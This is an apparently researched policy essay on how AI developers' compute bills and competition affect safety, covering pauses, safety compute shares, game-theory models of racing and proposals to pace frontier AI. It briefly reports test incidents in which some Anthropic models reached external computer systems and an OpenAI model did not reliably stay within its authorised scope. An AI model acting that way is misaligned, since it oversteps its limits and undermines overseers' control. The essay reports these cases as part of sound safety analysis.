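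In theory, a bill that a developer must pay no matter what it does shouldn't affect its decisions. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion for compute this quarter. Delaying a release until next quarter would cost it $5 billion in sales, but the extra testing would save it an average of $8 billion in damage from failures. It should wait, because waiting leaves it $3 billion better off on average and it owes the $20 billion either way. But if it has only $18 billion in cash, waiting would leave it $2 billion short, while releasing now would bring in enough to pay the bill.

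Early spending adds most to competitive pressure when a developer is close to running out of money. It could also weaken safety if managers are unwilling to leave expensive chips idle, if paying work takes chips away from safety research, or if lenders and shareholders influence release dates.

### Do the bills force earlier releases?

Anthropic describes much of this pressure in its prospectus. New models drive usage and revenue, and the company says it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that because the company has largely fixed bills and variable revenue, slow growth could strain its cash and make it more likely to default on its financing agreements. Two customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, according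 to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), so losing either to a better model would hurt its revenue.

But Anthropic isn't close to running out of money. The $131.7 billion it held at the end of June 2026 would cover about 22 months of payments at the rate due in the year to September 2027, assuming no revenue and no other costs. Its operations also brought in $3.9 billion more than they used in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi. The bills will grow as more capacity arrives, so the pressure could become much stronger.

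Competition explains the releases with a known motive better than compute commitments do. In September 2026, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown days earlier. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a financial reason to look competitive, but the sources described the possible release as a response to OpenAI.

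The best-known reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were given days to examine new models, when they had previously had months, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

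OpenAI shortened these tests before it announced its largest compute contracts. Myers West's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* lists commitments of $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $38 billion to Amazon, all made public between September and November 2025. OpenAI was already planning enormous data centres by early 2025, so its spending could have contributed. But competition was enough to shorten the tests before most of these commitments existed.

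The pace of research could also shorten testing, even at a developer with plenty of cash. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that AI systems may one day develop new models too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

### Does a pause leave expensive chips idle?

When a developer stops training, it still has to pay for the chips. Anthropic used about $1 billion of compute a month for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so halting these activities completely would have wasted about $1 billion a month unless the company found another use for the chips. Once its five largest deals cost $103 billion a year, the same halt could leave $5.7 billion of compute idle each month, if the same share goes to these activities.

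How much a training pause costs a developer depends on whether it can use the chips for other work. Anthropic was short of compute for customers in 2026, so it could have used the chips freed by a pause to serve them. A short pause could have increased its income for a while.

That only works while customers are waiting and the chips suit their needs. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Chips are also most likely to sit idle when sales are weak, which is when losing progress on its next model would hurt the developer most.

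Anthropic warns that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Delayed revenue is a bigger problem for a company with fixed bills, while falling behind would worry any developer. The warning shows that Anthropic's managers know about these risks, but not that they have ever rejected a pause because of them, which a company would have little reason to announce.

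### Does safety research get enough compute?

Safety researchers need chips to test models, look for hidden flaws and try better safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that this work competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. During a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety work 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development, The Indian Express reports. If research and development takes about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, safety gets about 4% of the total. That week may not have been typical, and the figure depends on what Anthropic counts as safety.

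OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had never come close to delivering the compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he left that month that the team had been struggling for compute, and OpenAI then disbanded it.

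Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged compute would have become a smaller share of its total as the company bought more, because the pledge covered 20% of the compute it had in 2023. If its total compute had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have been 1.25% of the total after four years.

This case shows that a developer may put other work ahead of promised safety research, but it provides little evidence about the effects of early spending. OpenAI's safety team lacked chips while the company was short of them, and a larger, earlier order might have left more for everyone. Compute commitments are more likely to hurt safety research if a developer has plenty of chips but needs to sell nearly all their output to pay for them.

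### How Gan divides the chips

Gan asks whether capability research or customers should give up compute if safety research is to get more. In Gan's model, a developer divides its chips among these three uses, and a regulator sets the shares.

The model covers the period from when AI can automate programming to when it outperforms top human experts at everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of this risk builds up each month that a capable AI system is in use, and part comes with each gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk.

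The regulator can take extra safety compute from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays every later model. Slowing research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability appears, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will free up when it ends.

The regulator in the main comparison won't let customers lose more than about two months of average service. The table shows some of the best policies Gan found within that limit.

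| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers give up most at the start | 50% | Over 33%, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |
| Research gives up a constant share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

The last row assumes that customers can't use the chips freed when research ends. Some of the extra safety compute should then come from capability research, because customers lose less from a delay. If customers can use all those chips, the extra compute should all come from their share. Using more compute for safety early works well in either case, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger.

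The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not Gan's estimate. The group also supplied the 18-month figure. If the chance is 25% instead, taking compute from customers early cuts it to 14%.

Gan finds that once capability research takes more than about 64% of a developer's compute, some of the compute for additional safety work should come from that research in any case. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures it should slow capability research to free compute for safety. But the 73% includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the true research share could fall below the threshold. The conclusion also changes if customers lose more or less from a cut in their share of compute than Gan assumes.

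In this model, the regulator decides and the developer has no profits to protect. A real developer with bills to pay has a strong reason to protect the compute that serves its customers. If Anthropic moved a dollar of compute from customers to safety, it would give up about $4.50 of income. If it took the dollar from capability research, it would lose nothing immediately but might lose customers later if a rival released a better model. Heavy bills therefore make safety compete for compute mainly with capability research, the work a developer in a race least wants to slow.

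### What can lenders and shareholders demand?

A developer that buys compute before it has the revenue to pay for it needs outside money, and the people who provide that money may want some control. Lenders usually have little say as long as a borrower pays, but they gain a lot of influence if it is about to default. They could then press for quick sales over longer testing.

Outsiders can't easily see how much influence lenders already have. Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told a US Senate committee in 2026 that developers increasingly rely on complex and opaque financing. Companies often fund data centres through separate legal entities, which keeps the debt off the companies' balance sheets. She describes a race to the bottom in which firms take risks that the public will bear, but her main concern is financial losses, and she doesn't cite a case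 in which a lender hurried a model's release.

Shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. According to thezvi, a single special share gives the founders as a group 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, though the founders and employees together can overrule it. Thezvi considers the trust better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

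Investors can still influence the founders by selling their shares or refusing to buy more. A low share price would make it more expensive for a company to raise money again, and would hurt its employees too. But Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed a major training run for more than a month, and investors still paid more than the planned price when it listed. Perhaps they didn't mind the delay, or perhaps rapid growth mattered much more to them.

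### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

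The promise is therefore weakest when the race is closest, which is when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the greatest danger. Leads have been short, so Anthropic may rarely have one it considers significant.

The change is clear evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, but much weaker evidence that compute contracts can. The condition mentions rivals but not compute bills, and Anthropic signed some of its largest deals afterwards. It finalised its $110 billion agreement with Amazon in April and its agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic was already planning heavy spending in February, so the expected bills may have added to the pressure, but a developer with no long contracts could have made the same change.

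Anthropic updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. Thezvi interprets the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

### Pauses despite the bills

Anthropic did stop some work in 2026, regardless of what its policy required. It delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It also suspended certain security evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning after some of its models reached external computer systems during tests. Anthropic said in an August post that the second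 pause lasted several weeks.

After a serious security incident in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

A second, smaller incident in September led OpenAI to halt training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems, so it was still using some of its chips for safety work. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI barred the models from the internet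 when training restarted.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to a Reuters account of a Wall Street Journal report. Thezvi, writing after Anthropic filed its prospectus, was looking ahead to a version 6.2.

These decisions are strong evidence against the idea that a developer with huge compute commitments can't afford to stop. The shelved release is especially strong evidence because OpenAI gave up a product that customers might have paid for, while a training pause mostly delays future sales.

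The cost of delaying a new model is hard to measure. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter had other likely causes, and much of the cost may come later. If the model would have raised Anthropic's third-quarter sales by a tenth, each month of delay would have cost about $570 million. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra when it shelved the newer version, which probably limited its losses.

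None of this shows how the companies would handle a longer pause. The pauses lasted weeks, and most of the companies' compute commitments fall due in later years. The companies also paused after something had gone wrong or to fix a known weakness, and protecting a model from theft is good for business as well as safety. A year-long precautionary pause while sales were falling would be a much harder test. Pauses that companies considered and rejected are also harder to see than the ones they took.

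### Must a careful developer stay at the frontier?

Developers that worry about the dangers of AI defend spending early in three main ways. One is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for a careful company to be among those building it. Anthropic suggests in its prospectus that it is well placed to deal with the risks because it takes a different approach from a typical company. A developer without frontier models would find it harder to study their flaws, and might get less attention from rivals and governments.

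Whether this defence works depends on how the other developers respond. Suppose two careless developers are in a race that has a 30% chance of ending in disaster. A careful developer joins, with a one-in-three chance of winning and a 10% risk of disaster if it wins. If the others don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls to about 23%. But if they respond by cutting corners, and the risk when one of them wins rises to 42%, the overall risk rises to about 31%. The careful developer's entry reduces the overall risk only if the risk when a rival wins stays below 40%.

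Nobody has measured how AI companies actually respond to their rivals, and the recent evidence is mixed. When Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This fits the argument that a company can influence its rivals by staying at the frontier. But staying there also exposes the company to its rivals' influence. Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause because of competitors, and it considered a new release in response to OpenAI's.

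The defence also leaves open how much compute is enough. A developer might need models good enough for rivals to take it seriously, but not the best ones. Anthropic, at least, remained influential in the debate despite running short of compute in 2026.

### Does more compute buy more safety?

Another defence is that a developer with more chips can use more of them for safety. For example, OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses during its September pause, which would have been harder for a developer with almost no spare compute.

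But the same order also speeds up capability research. In Gan's baseline, safety research depends on the share of compute it gets and not on the total amount. Half of what researchers would learn with a 5% share needs no dedicated compute at all, since they can learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so with a share of s per cent, the speed of learning is

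0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5)

compared with its speed at 5%. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

If the developer has twice as much compute throughout, capability research speeds up, and under Gan's equations the most advanced system arrives after about 14.4 months instead of 18. If safety research still gets 5% of the compute, safety researchers will have learned a fifth less by then than they would have in 18 months with the original compute. To learn as much as before, they would need about 11% of the larger total, or roughly 4.5 times as much compute as they had originally.

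Gan also considers versions in which safety research benefits from the total amount of compute, so the share would have to rise less. It might not have to rise at all if the developer used the new chips only for customers and safety. A larger order can therefore make AI safer if the developer limits how much of it goes to capability research. The OpenAI pledge shows why a voluntary promise to set such a limit may not be enough.

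### Would waiting cause a sudden jump?

The remaining defence is that slowing down now could make progress more abrupt later. If developers stop training larger models while chips keep improving and piling up, whoever starts again could use them all at once. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang. The resulting large jump in capability would give people less time to notice problems and adapt than steady progress would.

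Gan's equations show how large the effect might be. They assume that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes capability research twice as fast. If a developer paused for 12 months while its compute kept growing, it would have four times as much compute when it resumed. The remaining progress to the most advanced system would then take about 11 months instead of 18, so the year-long pause would delay that system by only about five months.

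In that model, the pause would still reduce the risk, because safety research continues during it and everything learned from weaker AI systems applies to stronger ones. People who worry about an overhang are likely to doubt that all of those lessons carry over. If researchers can only discover the problems of a powerful system by studying one, a year spent with weaker systems helps less, and a rapid jump afterwards is more dangerous.

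Even then, an overhang is a reason for developers to use chips steadily after buying them, but it isn't a reason to order them early. Chips pile up during a pause only if suppliers keep making them, and suppliers expand because developers place orders. With fewer orders, fewer chips would be sitting unused when training resumed. Other buyers might take some of the supply, but much of today's construction depends on contracts with AI developers.

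Long commitments can therefore create the overhang that this defence warns about. The investment firm Invesco noted in September 2026 that Anthropic didn't appear to have changed its spending plans after Amodei called for slower development. If Anthropic slowed its research while the chips it had ordered kept arriving, it would end the slowdown with far more unused computing power than it had at the start, unless customers needed all of it.

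## What would make it rational to slow down?

A developer that slows down on its own becomes less likely to be first and still has to pay for the compute it has ordered. It would have more reason to slow down if being first were worth less, if moving fast had greater downsides, or if it could rely on its rivals to slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan estimates how much a shared limit would slow the race and how much of the race is due to the prize for being first.

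### The price of a month's delay

Gan again looks at the takeoff period, the stretch from automated programming to AI that outperforms top human experts, but this time with three competing developers. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for capability research. When they race, they use half their compute for research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that limits all three at once, they take 69 months.

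To see why, compare what a developer loses from a month's delay with how much safer the delay makes it. Danger adds up over the takeoff period to a total, H, and the chance of a catastrophe that ruins all three developers is

1 − e^(−H)

When the three developers race, H is 1.39 and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three took a month longer, safety researchers would learn more before each new capability arrived, and H would fall by about 0.083. If only one took a month longer, H would fall by a third as much, about 0.028, because the other two would be as dangerous as before. The slower developer would be about 2.8% more likely to survive, which would make its business worth about 2.8% more.

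In Gan's model, a developer that survives has a business worth 1, and the winner gets a further 3. With three developers equally likely to win, each expects 1 + 3/3, or 2. Arriving a month late cuts a developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7%, which costs it 0.05, or 2.5% of the 2 it expected. Getting its money a month later costs another 0.25%. The developer gains only as much from the delay as it loses, about 2.75% in total, so it has no reason to slow down.

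If all three wait together, none falls behind the others. Each gives up only 0.25% and becomes more than 8% likelier to survive. They would want to keep slowing down until another month of delay gained them only 0.25%, at which point the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

### How much of the race does the prize explain?

Gan's developers race partly to win the prize and partly because each ignores how its restraint would protect its rivals. The table shows what happens when one or both reasons are absent.

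| Does speed help win a prize? | Do developers count the danger to rivals? | Compute used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 50% | 75% |
| No | No | 0.33% | 12% |
| Yes | Yes | 3.1% | 33% |
| No | Yes | 0.06% | 6% |

A common rule has the same effect as removing both reasons, and it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the prize on its own cuts the chance by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. If developers already counted the danger to their rivals, the chance would be 33%, and removing the prize would cut it by 27 points, or 39% of the 69 points. The average of these two shares is 65%.

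The order matters because the two reasons strengthen each other. A developer that ignores the danger to two rivals counts only a third of the benefit of slowing down, so even a modest prize for being first can outweigh it.

Removing the prize also accounts for less of the reduction when AI is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, removing the prize accounts for either 69% or 20% of the reduction, depending on the order in which the changes are made, with an average of 44%.

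### What Gan assumes

The 18 months and the 75% are again illustrative figures from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into research, and sets the benefit of a head start to match that split. With this setting, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be to produce such a race, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

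If the danger is low enough, developers have reason to race even without a prize for winning. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, a developer that waited a month alone would gain about 0.2%, less than the 0.25% it would lose by being paid later. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5–10%, although these aren't estimates for a race at full speed. If they are right, a smaller prize would probably do little to slow developers, but a rule that made them all wait could still help, because each would gain about 0.6%.

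The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months, however slowly the developers go. With 0.06% of compute, researchers would wait almost five years to have as many chips as racing developers start with. If developers reacted to the rule by ordering fewer chips, the takeoff period would last much longer.

A milder rule, under which developers can delay by no more than 12 months, is easier to imagine. The best common share for research is then 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. Both versions of the rule are chosen to maximise the developers' profits. Gan leaves out customers, who would wait longer for better models, and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

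### Making first place worth less

In Gan's model, cutting the winner's prize from 3 to 1 reduces research to about 8% of compute and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. This works almost as well as the 12-month rule and doesn't require anyone to monitor research.

A windfall clause is one way to shrink the prize. In the earlier example, the winner gave a third of the prize to the loser. The original proposal, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues made in 2020, is for the winner to give a large part of any exceptional profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this version to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader's safety is its lead divided by the developers' enmity. The clause changes enmity from e to

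e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Here τ is the share of the prize the winner gives away. The term d is 0 if developers value the donations as much as their own profits and 1 if they don't value them at all.

If a leader has a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 1 and a pledge to give away half the prize, safety stays at 0.3 when developers don't care about the donations, because the winner gets less but the losers still get nothing they want. Safety rises to 0.45 if developers value a donated dollar at 50 cents, and to 0.6 if they value it as much as a dollar of profit. A clause should therefore work better if the money goes to something the losing developers care about, or to the developers themselves.

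Developers might refuse to sign the clause if their rivals could keep all their money, so it could be written to take effect only once every competitor has signed. In the model, developers gain from signing in a wide range of cases, and they gain most when the race is most dangerous.

Enforcing a promise to share the windfall is harder, because a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If early spending had left the winner owing hundreds of billions of dollars for compute, it would also have to pay its suppliers before it had a windfall to share. In the raffle model, developers spend most of the prize's value trying to win it, so a promise to share the rest would do little for the losers.

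### Making speed cost more

A government could also raise the price of compute. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager studied this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), using a model in which developers divide their spending between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

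Suppose that halving a developer's compute halves its performance but lowers its safety by only a fifth. Expensive compute would then reduce performance more than safety, and the opposite would be true if the figures were reversed.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, but subsidising a developer only slightly more careful than its rivals often makes disaster more likely.

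A government could combine the two policies by taxing compute for capability research and using the money to subsidise safety work. Gan's results suggest that the subsidy would do much less without the tax. If every developer had to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, racing developers would raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also covered research.

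Developers have already agreed the price of much of their compute for years ahead, so a tax on new orders would mainly hit newcomers and might protect the companies that bought early. A tax on using chips for capability research would also cover existing contracts, while still letting a developer sell the same capacity to customers to pay its bills. Tan's proposed liability would make speed more expensive only when a developer deployed its system, long after it had ordered the compute.

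### Why one developer can't do it alone

In Gan's model of three developers, if one cut its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, since each would have only one strong rival left. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The other two could still cause a catastrophe, and the developer that cut its research the most would have given up much of its chance of winning.

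A voluntary agreement among all three developers wouldn't last either, because once everyone had slowed down, any of them could gain by speeding up again. It would last only if there were a penalty for breaking it or if being ahead were no longer an advantage.

Gan finds that open source could remove that advantage. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up all of them. A developer that slowed down would make the whole industry safer and keep its own chance of winning the prize. Developers would then choose the same pace as under a common rule.

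Publication is less complete in practice. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and one that keeps some of its research secret can still race. Foreign rivals can also read the findings.

Gan also assumes that the developers have equal compute. If they shared their findings but had unequal compute, the developer with the most chips could test more ideas and train larger models, so it might still get ahead. Publishing everything could then shift the race from better methods to more compute, and give developers even more reason to order chips early.

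### What have developers promised?

Developers and governments have started to discuss slowing down, but few of their promises limit speed and none limits spending on compute.

| Promise or proposal | Whom it binds | Who checks it | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to success |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | None |
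| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Outside evaluators | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Outside auditors and board committees | None |
| Anthropic's own measures, November 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | A 14-day wait and a delayed training run |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Frontier developers, if it passes | Regulators and outside evaluators | A wait of 60–90 days and capability thresholds |

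OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." If Amodei's 50/50 hunch in February 2026 was right, Anthropic was near that point. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and when leads last only weeks, it can easily conclude that no rival is ahead.

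More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July letter, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. They were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

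Amodei (2026) went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits with government support, and that those countries try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to letting in evaluators, and OpenAI made the same promise. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk supported the call to slow down but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. In Gan's model, the systems are risky before anyone sells them, so holding back products without slowing research would do little to reduce the danger.

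Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each agreed to set up internal controls, a team to make sure those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord has no penalties and lets each developer choose its own speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. The audits could still make AI safer if they led developers to put more effort into safety.

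The latest step was a meeting between the companies and the government on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the government task force following up on the Accord is also meant to keep America ahead in AI. The task force is therefore unlikely to press for a slower pace.

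### Amodei's proposed speed limit

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its most direct limit on speed would make developers wait 60–90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei didn't say where those thresholds should be.

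Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. It is also delaying a training run by at least six weeks. Amodei calls both measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The difference between 14 days and 60–90 days fits Gan's account of restraint. Because the median model leads for only about seven weeks, a developer that waited 60 days alone could lose its lead before it started again. If all developers waited 60 days, their order could stay the same.

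Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. One argument for this is that, as methods improve, a fixed limit on compute would soon allow much more capable models. But inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure what a model can do, especially if the developer wants to hide it.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause because he thinks that AI has great benefits, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

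### Could anyone check?

A developer will slow down in response to its rivals only if it can tell that they have slowed down. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see the new one. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move the run, since the company also disclosed a delay in its prospectus and could face legal trouble for lying there. Most promises about research don't carry that legal risk.

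Embedded evaluators could help if they had enough access to see what a company was training and which models it was using for research. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that developers aren't giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Guarding the secrets that keep a developer ahead therefore makes its promises harder to check.

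Evaluators also have to notice cheating in time. *AI breakout time* (2026) borrows an idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. If a developer could break an agreement and build a forbidden system in two months, but its rivals needed three months to find out, the rivals would have good reason not to trust the agreement. A lower limit or fewer chips available for training would give them more warning.

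### Would the agreement be legal?

Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back better products. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had already proposed a narrower form in 2023, in which developers would pause together when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities.

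Gan notes that American authorities don't automatically ban qualifying joint research and standard-setting, but weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. They may therefore treat an agreement about safety or the pace of research differently from one about prices. But a court might still reject a pact among the largest developers to delay their next models. A law requiring the delay would avoid this problem and would also bind developers that refused to sign a pact.

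### Developers outside the rule

Amodei's law would apply only to frontier developers. As training gets cheaper, a company too small to be covered today might reach the same capabilities in a few years, so the law would have to cover it by then.

Chinese developers are a more immediate problem. If American developers stopped for a year while everyone else kept the same pace, the four-month lag of open-weight models suggests that the Americans would lose their lead well before the year ended. In practice the lead would probably last longer, because Chinese developers have fewer chips and learn partly from American models, so an American pause would slow them too. Thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow considerably more caution than Amodei proposes.

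Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement on safety. The restrictions protect the lead that would let the US slow down without falling behind, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theory study for RAND, finds that a shared risk of catastrophe could create the conditions for wider cooperation, but that other features of the race push both countries towards conflict.

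### What happens to the chips already on order?

Invesco argued in September that a real slowdown would threaten one of the two main sources of demand for compute, the other being wider use of existing models. Developers would have to rely on customers to use the capacity. If Anthropic had to cut capability research to the 7.7% in Gan's milder rule, it could have about three times as much compute to sell as it used for paying customers in the first half of 2026, not counting the new capacity it has ordered. It would probably have to cut its prices to find enough customers, and every other developer would be doing the same.

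Developers could much more easily afford a legal limit on using compute for research if it took effect gradually, or if they could cancel or postpone deliveries when it applied. Most of Anthropic's commitments don't allow cancellation or postponement, and suppliers would charge more for that flexibility because they would bear the loss if the limit took effect.

A limit could reduce chip orders before it took effect. A developer that was sure the limit would bind everyone in 2029 would have less reason to order chips for research in 2027, since extra chips could no longer win it the race. It would still order what it expected customers to need. A developer that doubted the limit would hold might order the research chips anyway, and it would then have reason to oppose the limit to protect an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.
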